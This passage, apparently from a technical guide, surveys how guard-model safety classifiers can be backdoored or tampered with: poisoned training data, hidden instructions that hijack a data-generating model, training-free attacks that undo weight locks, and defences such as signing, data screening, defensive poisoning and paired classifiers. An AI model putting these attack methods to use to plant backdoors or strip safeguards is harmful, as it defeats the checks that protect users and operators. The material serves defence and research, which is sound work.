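An Internet-Draft by Sharif proposes a signed chain from the training data to each output. According to the draft, Sigstore's signatures on model files don't cover the provenance of training data, and common SBOM formats describe a model's ancestry without proving it. The draft is one person's proposal and hasn't been adopted as a standard. With such a chain, an operator investigating a wrong "safe" verdict could identify the model version and dataset behind it, but the wrong verdict would still have a valid signature.

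### What each measure guarantees

| Measure | Change it detects | Who the operator must trust | Backdoor it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Any change to the file since someone computed the expected hash | The source of the expected hash | One already in the file |
| Pinned version | A later update, or a different model under the same name | Whoever chose the version, and the download software | One already in that version |
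| Publisher's signature | A change after signing, or a file from another signer | The publisher and whoever controls its key or login | One that was in the model when the publisher signed it |
| Public signing log | A signature the publisher didn't authorise, if the publisher is watching | The log's operator and the identity provider | One in a release the publisher meant to sign |
| Operator's signed manifest | A change to any listed part, including the template and threshold | The staff who approve changes, and the program that checks the hashes | One in a part the staff approved |
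| Provenance record or AI bill of materials | A parent or dataset that doesn't match the record, if the operator can obtain it | The record's author | One from poisoned data, whether listed or omitted |
| Reproducible training | Weights that the stated data and code don't produce | Whoever repeats the training | One that the stated data, code or random numbers produce |
| Attested hardware | The same, without repeating the training | The chip's manufacturer and whoever reviewed the code | One that the stated data, code or random numbers produce |

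## What does locking a model's weights guarantee?

At best, locking a model's weights guarantees that changing them will take more effort. A lock is meant to make the weights difficult to change, whereas hashes and signatures reveal a change afterwards. No known lock makes changes impossible. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning too much trouble.

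An operator can also "lock" a model by making its file read-only, so that nobody can overwrite it on the operator's server. Like pinning a version, this protects only that deployment. An attacker can still download the public weights, fine-tune them elsewhere and publish the result. Weight locking, which the developer applies before release, is meant to make every downloaded copy resist fine-tuning.

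### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, an early and influential lock. During training, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. If θ stands for the weights and A(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, training minimises

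L(θ) = average of H(A(θ)) over the simulated attacks + λ·R(θ)

H measures how harmful the attacked copy is, R measures the loss of ordinary ability, and λ sets the balance between them. TAR's developers called it the first method to withstand the attacks they tried.

But a defence that withstands one set of attacks may not withstand others. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, cite evidence that simple changes to the attacker's training settings broke defences of this kind. Unlearning, which trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge, is similarly fragile. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More* (2025) reports that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading methods.

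Some attackers don't need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and SEAM against tampering that takes little compute and no training. SEAM is a newer lock designed so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model's general abilities. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave a harmful answer to requests from the BeaverTails dataset.

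| Lock | Before tampering | After tampering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% |

The last column favors the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues counted a success if any of 96 variations of the attack worked. TAR clearly held up better than SEAM here. On HarmBench, another set of requests, the paper gives TAR's figure as 33% in one table and 77% in another, so TAR's general level of protection is unclear. When the researchers included this kind of tampering in the training, the tampering's success rate fell by only 10% to 20%.

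*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at ICML 2026, tested training-free tampering on three other models and also found large increases in harmful answers. Only one of the three, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, had a self-destructing lock like SEAM. Another had safety measures built into its initial training.

A high rate of harmful answers can overstate an attack's success. *TamperBench* (2026) describes tampered models that comply with harmful requests but have lost so much ability that their answers would be of little practical use. According to *TamperBench*, locks are also difficult to compare because studies use different data, measures and attacks.

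### Making training more expensive

Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple see a basic problem with training a model's weights to resist further training, because the attacker has the same tools as the developer. Their method, DLR-Lock, instead changes the model's architecture to exploit a difference between running a model and training it. A model that is only running can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them. Training needs those results again to work out how to change the weights, so it has to store them or compute them twice.

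DLR-Lock replaces each feed-forward block, a part of the model that processes every token separately, with a long chain of thin layers. Each layer updates the token's representation h, a list of d numbers:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αᵢ·Uᵢ·σ(Vᵢ·norm(hᵢ))

V compresses the d numbers into r numbers, σ is a simple non-linear function, and U expands the result back to d numbers. The factor α scales each layer's contribution, and norm rescales h. The developer first trains each chain to imitate the block it replaces, then trains all the chains together to match the original model's output.

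The smallest Qwen3 model the researchers locked has 0.6 billion parameters, with d = 1,024 and r = 32. Each chain has 141 layers. For every token, ordinary training stores about 3d + 2r numbers per layer, or roughly 442,000 per chain. An attacker can save memory by recomputing some of these numbers instead of storing them, but that takes more computation.

When the researchers fine-tuned this model on Wikipedia text, the locked version needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the original to reach the same quality. Including the recomputation, it needed at least 6.4 times as much computation. It took 109 times as long, though Sakamoto and colleagues treat this as an upper limit because it includes slow, unoptimised code. The corresponding figures for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were 13.3 times as much computation and 189 times as long. Neither locked model matched its original's best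 result.

The effect of locking depended heavily on the task. The team also trained and locked its own models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the three sizes, with the unlocked model set to 1.

| Fine-tuning task | Training data needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 2.4 to 3.1 | 40 to 62 |
| Harmful instructions | 1.9 to 3.2 | 17 to 39 |
| Source code | 1.5 to 1.6 | 26 to 40 |
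| Sentiment classification | About 1 | 15 to 29 |

For harmful instructions, the time column compares how long each model took to reach its own best result. The researchers measured how well the models learned to predict harmful text, but did not check whether the models' answers became more harmful.

Sentiment classification is the task most like a guard model's. The locked models needed about as many examples to learn it as the unlocked ones, but still took longer. Sakamoto and colleagues suspect that a trained language model already separates positive from negative sentences internally, so fine-tuning has little left to change.

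Locking also reduced model quality. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73% to 58%. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between Qwen's original training data and the data they used for locking, and to too little training for a model of that size. Their own models dropped by at most 2.9 percentage points on any multiple-choice test, but those models scored close to chance on MMLU before locking, so their scores on that test had little room to fall.

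The lock slows ordinary use too. With the deepest chains and specially written code, the locked 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 took 1.22 times as long as the original to process texts of about 32,000 tokens, and 2.35 times as long for texts of about 1,000. Guard models often process short messages, so their slowdown will probably be closer to the higher figure. Shallower chains run faster but make the lock weaker.

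An attacker with enough money can undo DLR-Lock with about as much computation as it took to apply, and can then share the unlocked model with everyone else. Locking the smallest Qwen3 model took about 6.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations. A GPU that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would need a little over four hours, though the thin layers would slow it down in practice. Large models take more computation to convert, so their locks are harder to undo.

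### Blocking updates from harmful text

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lock meant to block harmful fine-tuning but allow harmless fine-tuning. Its Unidirectional Safety Gate sits after the model's last main layer and lets information through when the model runs. If the training text looks harmful, the gate blocks the gradients, which are the signals used to update earlier layers.

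Let h be the model's representation of a token as it reaches the gate. The developer collects harmful examples and builds a matrix W from directions in which their representations have almost no component, so hW is close to zero for those examples. The gate multiplies h by the number s = hWhᵀ, giving y = s·h. Since yWyᵀ = s³, a second layer takes the cube root to recover s, then divides y by s to restore h. The model's output therefore stays almost the same. But every term in the gate's gradient contains hW, so the training signal from harmful text nearly vanishes.

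In practice, the gate sets the gradient to zero whenever

‖hW‖ / ‖h‖ ≤ τ

The bars denote the size of a list of numbers. The developer chooses the threshold τ before release. In the main experiments, τ was just high enough to block every harmful example the researchers had set aside for choosing it. The researchers then fine-tuned two models on about 100 harmful examples at a time. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers and how many harmless training examples the gate let through.

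| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | After, without the gate | After, with the gate | Harmless examples let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, JailbreakBench | 4% | 55% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen3 14B, HarmBench | 5% | 29% | 5% | 100% |
| Qwen3 14B, BeaverTails | 7% | 21.5% | 7% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, JailbreakBench | 1% | 74% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 4% | 37% | 4% | 100% |
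| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTails | 3.5% | 78% | 3.5% | 69% |

The gate's perfect record is only limited evidence of how well it works. The attacker trained only on examples that the gate already covered, and only in layers that come before it. With every gradient blocked, those layers received no training signal, so the unchanged figures largely follow from the design. An attacker with different examples would be a harder test. Harmful texts that the researchers left out when building W tended to score lower than harmless ones, which suggests that the gate would catch some unfamiliar material.

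The gate also becomes less selective as the developer tries to cover more kinds of harm. The exact version of the method could handle only 13 to 91 harmful examples, depending on the model and dataset. An approximate version could handle more, but with 500 examples and a threshold that blocked 95% of harmful text, it let through only a little over 60% of harmless text.

A user could disable the lock by accident, because even harmless fine-tuning can disturb the gate. In one test, the researchers continued training Qwen3 on harmless data of an unfamiliar kind. With moderate updates, the gate still blocked all the harmful examples, but the share of harmless ones it let through fell from 79% to 59%. With large updates, it stopped blocking harmful examples altogether.

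The scheme works only if the gate stays in place. Huang, Zeng and colleagues exclude attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain it because, they argue, this requires far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That is a large assumption when the attacker has the model's files. The researchers suggest merging the gate into neighbouring layers to make it harder to remove, but describe their work on this as preliminary.

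### Would a lock protect a guard model?

None of these studies tested whether locking a safety classifier's weights stops someone from planting a backdoor. Their results on other models support some inferences about safety classifiers.

| Possible effect of a lock | Measured on other models | Inference for guard models |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a backdoor costs more | DLR-Lock made fine-tuning slower on every task tested | Poisoning a locked copy would probably take longer too |
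| Legitimate fine-tuning suffers | DLR-Lock slowed harmless tasks, and the gate blocked up to 31% of harmless examples in the main experiments and 41% in a test with further training | Operators would find it harder to adapt or repair a classifier |
| An existing backdoor survives | The gate barely changed the model's output on harmless text | The gate would probably preserve a backdoor as well |
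| An attacker substitutes another model or template | Not tested | The lock would prevent neither |

The extra cost may not deter a serious attacker. Paxton-Fear, the lecturer who backdoored a code-writing model, spent less than $100. If a lock multiplied that by 29, the largest increase in time for sentiment classification, the attack would still cost less than $2,900. An operator who updates a classifier every month would pay the higher price each time, but an attacker might pay it only once.

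Small guard models gain even less from locking. Sakamoto and colleagues assume that the attacker can't afford to train a comparable model. That may be true of Llama Guard 4, but Prompt Guard 2 has at most 86 million parameters, and many attackers could afford to build a similar model from an unlocked encoder.

The Unidirectional Safety Gate has a different problem in a classifier, because it doesn't take labels into account. Just before the classifier's output on a harmful text, h is the same whether the training label is "safe" or "unsafe", so the gate blocks both examples or neither. If it stopped an attacker from training the classifier to label weapons requests "safe", it would also stop the operator from training the classifier to flag new ones. It might not stop an attacker who wants the classifier to block a competitor's name, since the poisoned examples would be harmless texts labeled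 "unsafe", and the gate is designed to let harmless texts through.

A developer who unknowingly locks a backdoored model could make matters worse. On 500 harmless texts, the gated models always chose the same most likely next token as the originals. A gate that preserves ordinary behaviour this closely would probably preserve the response to a trigger too. The effect of DLR-Lock is harder to predict because it rebuilds much of the model by training on web text, which would rarely contain the trigger. The backdoor might weaken or survive. If it survived, removing it by fine-tuning would be harder than before the lock.

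A lock affects only the model it is part of. Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2 are already public and unlocked, so even if Meta locked the next version, an attacker could backdoor an old one and present it as a derivative of the new one. An attacker could also change the template without changing the locked weights. Checking every file against Meta's hashes would catch both attacks, whether or not the weights were locked.

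## How can operators keep poison out and limit the harm of a missed backdoor?

Operators can make poisoning harder by controlling who edits the training data and screening what goes into it. They can limit the harm of a missed backdoor by pairing the guard model with another model that is unlikely to have the same backdoor. Researchers have tested few of these measures on guard models, and the strongest results come from chat models.

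### Controlling changes to the data

Bowers and colleagues recommend restricting who inside a company can reach a classifier's fine-tuning data. An insider could put a backdoor in the wrapper code instead, but they suggest that poisoned data may be easier to hide, because labels are subtle and there may be no standard process for reviewing data. They also mention, but didn't test, automated review of every example and review of each change through version control, as programmers do with code.

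A log of changes narrows the search for poisoned examples, whereas a small random sample would probably miss them if there were only a few dozen. Suppose the log lists 300 added examples and 50 changed labels since the last audited version. If the poison arrived after that audit, it must be among those 350 entries, which one person can read in an afternoon. Harmful-looking texts newly labeled "safe" deserve attention first, because Lelle planted a backdoor that way, as did Bowers and colleagues.

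The log is less useful when somebody imports 10,000 outside examples at once, and useless if the people whose edits it records can also change it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) therefore proposes tamper-proof tracking of all training data, with filtering before training and a saved copy for later audits. It also suggests hiding the filter's details from people who might try to evade it. The note is rough and concerns far more capable AI systems, but a guard model's training set is much smaller and easier to track.

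### Screening examples before training

Reviewing label changes would not stop the attack on Llama Guard 4, because the poisoned examples were harmless texts that entered the training set already labelled "unsafe". Huang and colleagues tested two other defences against this attack. Both protect the automatic update process described earlier, in which a model writes variations of a submitted jailbreak. The attacker hides instructions in the jailbreak to hijack that model.

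In the first defence, another LLM inspected each submission before it reached that model. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. For the kind of poison that was hardest to spot, it missed 24.1%.

At the average rate, about two of an attacker's 18 poisoned submissions would get past the screen and become roughly six training examples. That is fewer than worked reliably in any of the experiments described earlier, though nobody has tested so few on Llama Guard 4. To get 18 through, the attacker would need to send about 175, or about 75 of the kind that is hardest to catch. The screen would flag most of them, so an operator who counts the flags should notice an attack that large.

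Deleting a flagged submission is safer than trying to repair it. In one study, removing the poison from correctly flagged submissions left 35% of them empty, and 56% still contained traces of the hidden instructions' structure.

The second defence replaced the model that writes the variations with Meta SecAlign 70B, which Meta had trained to resist hidden instructions. In the attack that made Llama Guard 4 block harmless questions about professional law, this cut the false alarm rate from 98% to 0%. The researchers didn't test it against the attack that lets harmful text through. It also can't help when poisoned examples reach the training set by another route, as they did in some of their experiments.

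Huang and colleagues warn against relying on either result because their hidden instructions were fixed and written by hand. An attacker who adapted the instructions to the defence could do much better. Other researchers have already broken SecAlign and several detectors with adaptive attacks.

A simpler screen looks for words that nearly always occur with one label. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, note that such a filter, proposed in 2023, works only on labelled data. Guard models are trained on labelled data, so the filter could catch a rare trigger word in their training sets. It would be less useful when the trigger is a theme, because many innocent subjects also occur almost entirely in safe texts.

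### Rewriting the training data

An operator who can't tell which examples are poisoned can have an LLM rewrite all of them, hoping that the triggers won't survive. In *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026), the LLM rewrites each training example guided by the most similar texts from a trusted collection of harmless ones.

Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned four chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on data containing five kinds of backdoor. Rewriting the data before fine-tuning, with harmless texts as a guide, cut average attack success from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting it without those texts cut attack success only to 40.2%. Quantising the fine-tuned models barely helped, leaving attack success at 71.5%.

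In the researchers' timing test, rewriting increased the total running time by 38.5%, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. It did not reduce the models' average scores on standard tests. The researchers also prove that the harmless texts increase the chance of a harmless rewrite, but not by how much.

The method would need major changes for a guard model, which has to learn from harmful texts. If the rewriter makes a weapons request harmless but the label stays "unsafe", the mislabelled example teaches the classifier to raise false alarms. A rewriter that preserved the harm might also preserve a trigger theme. In the attack on Llama Guard 4, the classifier learned from the trigger's absence, so the poisoned examples contained no trigger for a rewriter to remove. The attacker also gained access by hijacking a model used to rewrite text.

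### Planting triggers in order to remove them

In defensive poisoning, the defender adds backdoors to a model and then removes them, hoping to remove the attacker's backdoor too. In the first stage of Kim and Lee's version, the defender adds four triggers to 4% of the training data, each paired with a nonsense response. The model then tends to represent the defender's triggers and the attacker's similarly. When a defender's trigger changed the model's activations, 30% to 38% of the change lay along the two main directions of the attacker's trigger, compared with 0.1% or less for random directions.

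In the second stage, the defender trains the model on 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand. This training minimises

L = CE(x, y) − λ·log σ(π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d))

CE is the usual penalty for failing to give the correct response y to a clean input x. The input x_d is the same text with a defender's trigger added, y_d is the nonsense response, and π is the probability the model assigns to a response. The function σ increases with the ratio, so the loss falls as the correct response becomes more likely relative to the nonsense one, even with the trigger present. The constant λ sets the weight of this term.

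The table shows attack success on Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, for a backdoor that made the model insult its users.

| Defence | Rare word as trigger | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the 128 clean examples | 80.3% | 91.3% | 94.5% | 1.8% |
| Deleting unusual words from each input | 29.4% | 80.6% | 86.6% | 53.7% |
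| Replacing half the weights with a clean model's, then fine-tuning | 10.1% | 41.3% | 80.3% | 0.5% |
| Defensive poisoning | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

This defence also weakened the model's ordinary abilities somewhat. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters handled 90.4% of ordinary instructions correctly when trained on clean data, but only 77% to 81% after poisoning and this defence. The attack itself caused part of that drop.

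The number of defensive triggers also mattered. On a smaller Qwen3 model, one trigger stopped three kinds of attack, but the sentence-structure attack still worked 99% of the time. Four triggers cut attack success to 0.5% or less, but with six it was between 39% and 97%. An operator who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't measure how well the defence worked.

Kim and Lee tested only generative models, and their attacks poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than the few dozen examples that can backdoor a guard model. The first stage of their method also runs while the model trains on the suspect data, so the results don't show that the method can clean a model someone else has already trained.

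*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested a similar defence on a finished model that retrieves documents for a search assistant. The defenders planted their own backdoor and removed it, but the original survived. Pruning the weights and fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples didn't work either, leaving a gap of 29 to 30 points between ordinary and triggered performance on one test. Forethought lists it as an open question whether training known passwords into a model and out again would remove an unknown one. So far the answer seems to depend on the model and on when the defender steps in.

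*P2P* (2025) describes a variant in which the defender keeps using their own trigger. They train the model to answer with alternative labels when that trigger is present, then add it to every input so that the attacker's trigger no longer controls the output. *DUP* (2025) tries to remove backdoors from BERT and BART text classifiers through unlearning, covering word, sentence, structure and style triggers. The classifiers sorted reviews by sentiment and news by topic. These tasks are closer to a guard model's task than conversation is, but they don't involve safety labels.

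### Explaining the bad behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer leaves the poisoned examples in the training data but adds an instruction to the training examples telling the model to show the unwanted behaviour. The developer then omits the instruction when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Inoculation Prompting* that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

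In one backdoor experiment, the training data contained 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present. An instruction stating that the model misbehaves only when it sees an unusual token greatly weakened this effect. The developers didn't need to know the token or which examples were poisoned, but instructions that didn't mention a trigger worked much less well.

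The method is easy to apply because it needs no extra data or change to the training algorithm. However, Tan and colleagues found that some of the unwanted behaviour remained and that other prompts could bring it back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a more worrying case, in which a model trained on data that gave it an unwanted persona adopted that persona 31% of the time. After inoculation, it did so nearly 100% of the time when the inoculation prompt was present, so the prompt had become a trigger. A second prompt gave quite different results, so this can happen but may not be typical. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a variant that leaves substantially fewer of these accidental triggers.

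These experiments used only generative models. A developer could put such an instruction in Llama Guard's template during training, but the method would probably be of little use for Prompt Guard, which wasn't built to follow instructions.

### Starting again from a trusted model

The simplest way to remove a backdoor is to go back to a model from before the suspected poisoning and train it on data the operator trusts. This doesn't require guessing the trigger. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a Llama Guard 4 model fine-tuned on clean data still caught nearly all the requests containing the trigger.

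Retraining works only if the operator leaves out the poisoned data and the older model is clean. The difficulty depends mostly on the data. Training an adapter on a few thousand examples takes little compute, but an operator who can't tell which examples caused the problem may have to discard a whole dataset and accept a higher rate of ordinary errors until they can replace it.

### Two guard models and one backdoor

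A second guard model can catch what a backdoored one lets through, provided that it doesn't have the same backdoor. Suppose the application blocks a text if either model flags it. A harmful text then gets through only when both miss it. If their miss rates are p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the joint miss rate as

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

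where ρ is the correlation between the two models' misses. If the misses are independent, ρ is zero and only the first term remains.

| Pair of models | Each misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two clean models with independent errors | 10% and 10% | 1% |
| Two clean models, correlation 0.5 | 10% and 10% | 5.5% |
| One backdoored and one clean, on triggered texts | 96% and 10% | 9.6% if independent, 10% at most |
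| Two derivatives with the same backdoor, on triggered texts | 96% and 96% | 92% to 96% |

In the last row, each model flags only 4% of the triggered texts, so together they can't flag more than 8%. The second derivative catches very few that the first misses, even though ordinary tests might show the pair working well.

The 1% in the first row is optimistic. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around Vicuna, an older chat model, and compared which harmful requests got past each one. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards overlapped clearly less than that. Much of the overlap arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The ρ in the formula requires both models to see the same text, but the attacks used a different prompt for each safeguard, so 0.62 isn't that ρ. Still, the experiment doesn't support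 the assumption that different-looking safeguards fail independently.

In that group, one guard model cut the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. If the guard model in such a system had a backdoor, the operator could not rely on the number of other layers for protection.

Buying classifiers from two companies doesn't ensure that their errors are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that vendors train on overlapping public data and build on common base models. It cites an experiment in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. An operator should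 therefore choose two models with different base models and training data. Both must also do the same job, so Prompt Guard can't back up Llama Guard.

### The price in false alarms and delay

Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 wrongly flags 11% of harmless English texts. If two models each have that error rate and their errors are independent, an application that blocks any text flagged by either model will block 21% of harmless texts. The actual rate can be higher than such estimates. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate measurements that their seven safeguards would together refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but the assembled system refused 83%.

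If two models have independent false alarm rates of 11%, blocking only text that both flag would reduce false alarms to about 1%, but a backdoor in either model would then be enough to let harmful text through. Blocking text that either model flags would guard against this, but one poisoned model could then block harmless text, which requiring agreement protects against. An operator worried about both attacks can send disagreements to a third check. At false alarm rates of 11%, that would mean checking about 1,960 of every 10,000 harmless texts. At 1% each, it would be about 200, which a team of reviewers might manage.

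A second model adds less delay if it runs at the same time as the first, because the total time is then that of the slower model rather than the sum of both. Using a small second model can also limit the delay. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a group of small neural networks that checks a prompt in about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, roughly 400 times faster than LLM judges on the same hardware. The LLM judges were more accurate, though, and would run much faster on a GPU.

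### Using an older version to find suspicious changes

An operator who updates a guard model should keep running the previous version on a copy of the traffic. This adds computing costs but no delay, since the old version's labels don't affect users. The most useful cases for finding a backdoor that lets harmful text through are those the old version labels unsafe and the new one labels safe. The reverse cases are the most useful for finding a backdoor that blocks harmless text.

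Most disagreements will have innocent causes, such as a false alarm that the update fixed. Suppose the old version flags a text and the new one passes it in 1% of 100,000 cases, and an attacker has sent 20 harmful texts with a trigger. If the old version flags 90% of those and the new one misses all of them, 18 will be among about 1,000 disagreements. A reviewer reading at random could easily overlook them. Software that groups the disagreements by shared phrases or subjects might bring them together, but not if the attacker used the trigger only once.

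An older version of a classifier can serve as a check on a newer one only if it predates the suspected poisoning. Llama Guard 3 would be a poor check on Llama Guard 4 if the poison were in the training data they share.

### Keeping high-stakes decisions away from a single verdict

A "safe" verdict should not be enough to move money, release customer records or run code. Adding more guard models helps, but poisoned data or clever wording can fool any of them, so at least one check should not rely on a learned model. The bank from the earlier example could let its assistant prepare a transfer while ordinary software enforces a spending limit and the customer confirms the recipient in the bank's app. An attacker whose trigger got past every guard model would still need the customer's approval. Customers would find this confirmation a nuisance, so the bank would probably require it only for actions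 that are hard to undo.

### Before adopting a community fine-tune

1. Test the original model on texts from the application. If it works well enough, use it and stop here.
2. Find out who published the fine-tune, which parent it came from and what data went into it. Reject it if the publisher doesn't name the parent and the data.
3. If the data is public, screen it and use it to fine-tune a copy of the parent from the original developer. Use that model instead of the stranger's weights.
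4. If that isn't possible, pin one version of the fine-tune, record the hashes of all its files and read its template.
5. Set the fine-tune and its parent to the same false alarm rate. Compare them on harmful texts, with and without a wide range of added phrases. Reject the fine-tune if a phrase makes it miss many texts that the parent still flags. A clean result is a reason to continue, not proof that there is no backdoor.
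6. Run the fine-tune beside the current guard model for a few weeks without acting on its verdicts, and investigate the disagreements.
7. Deploy it only with a second guard model that has a different parent and different training data, and keep the previous version ready. If a second model costs too much, stay with the original.
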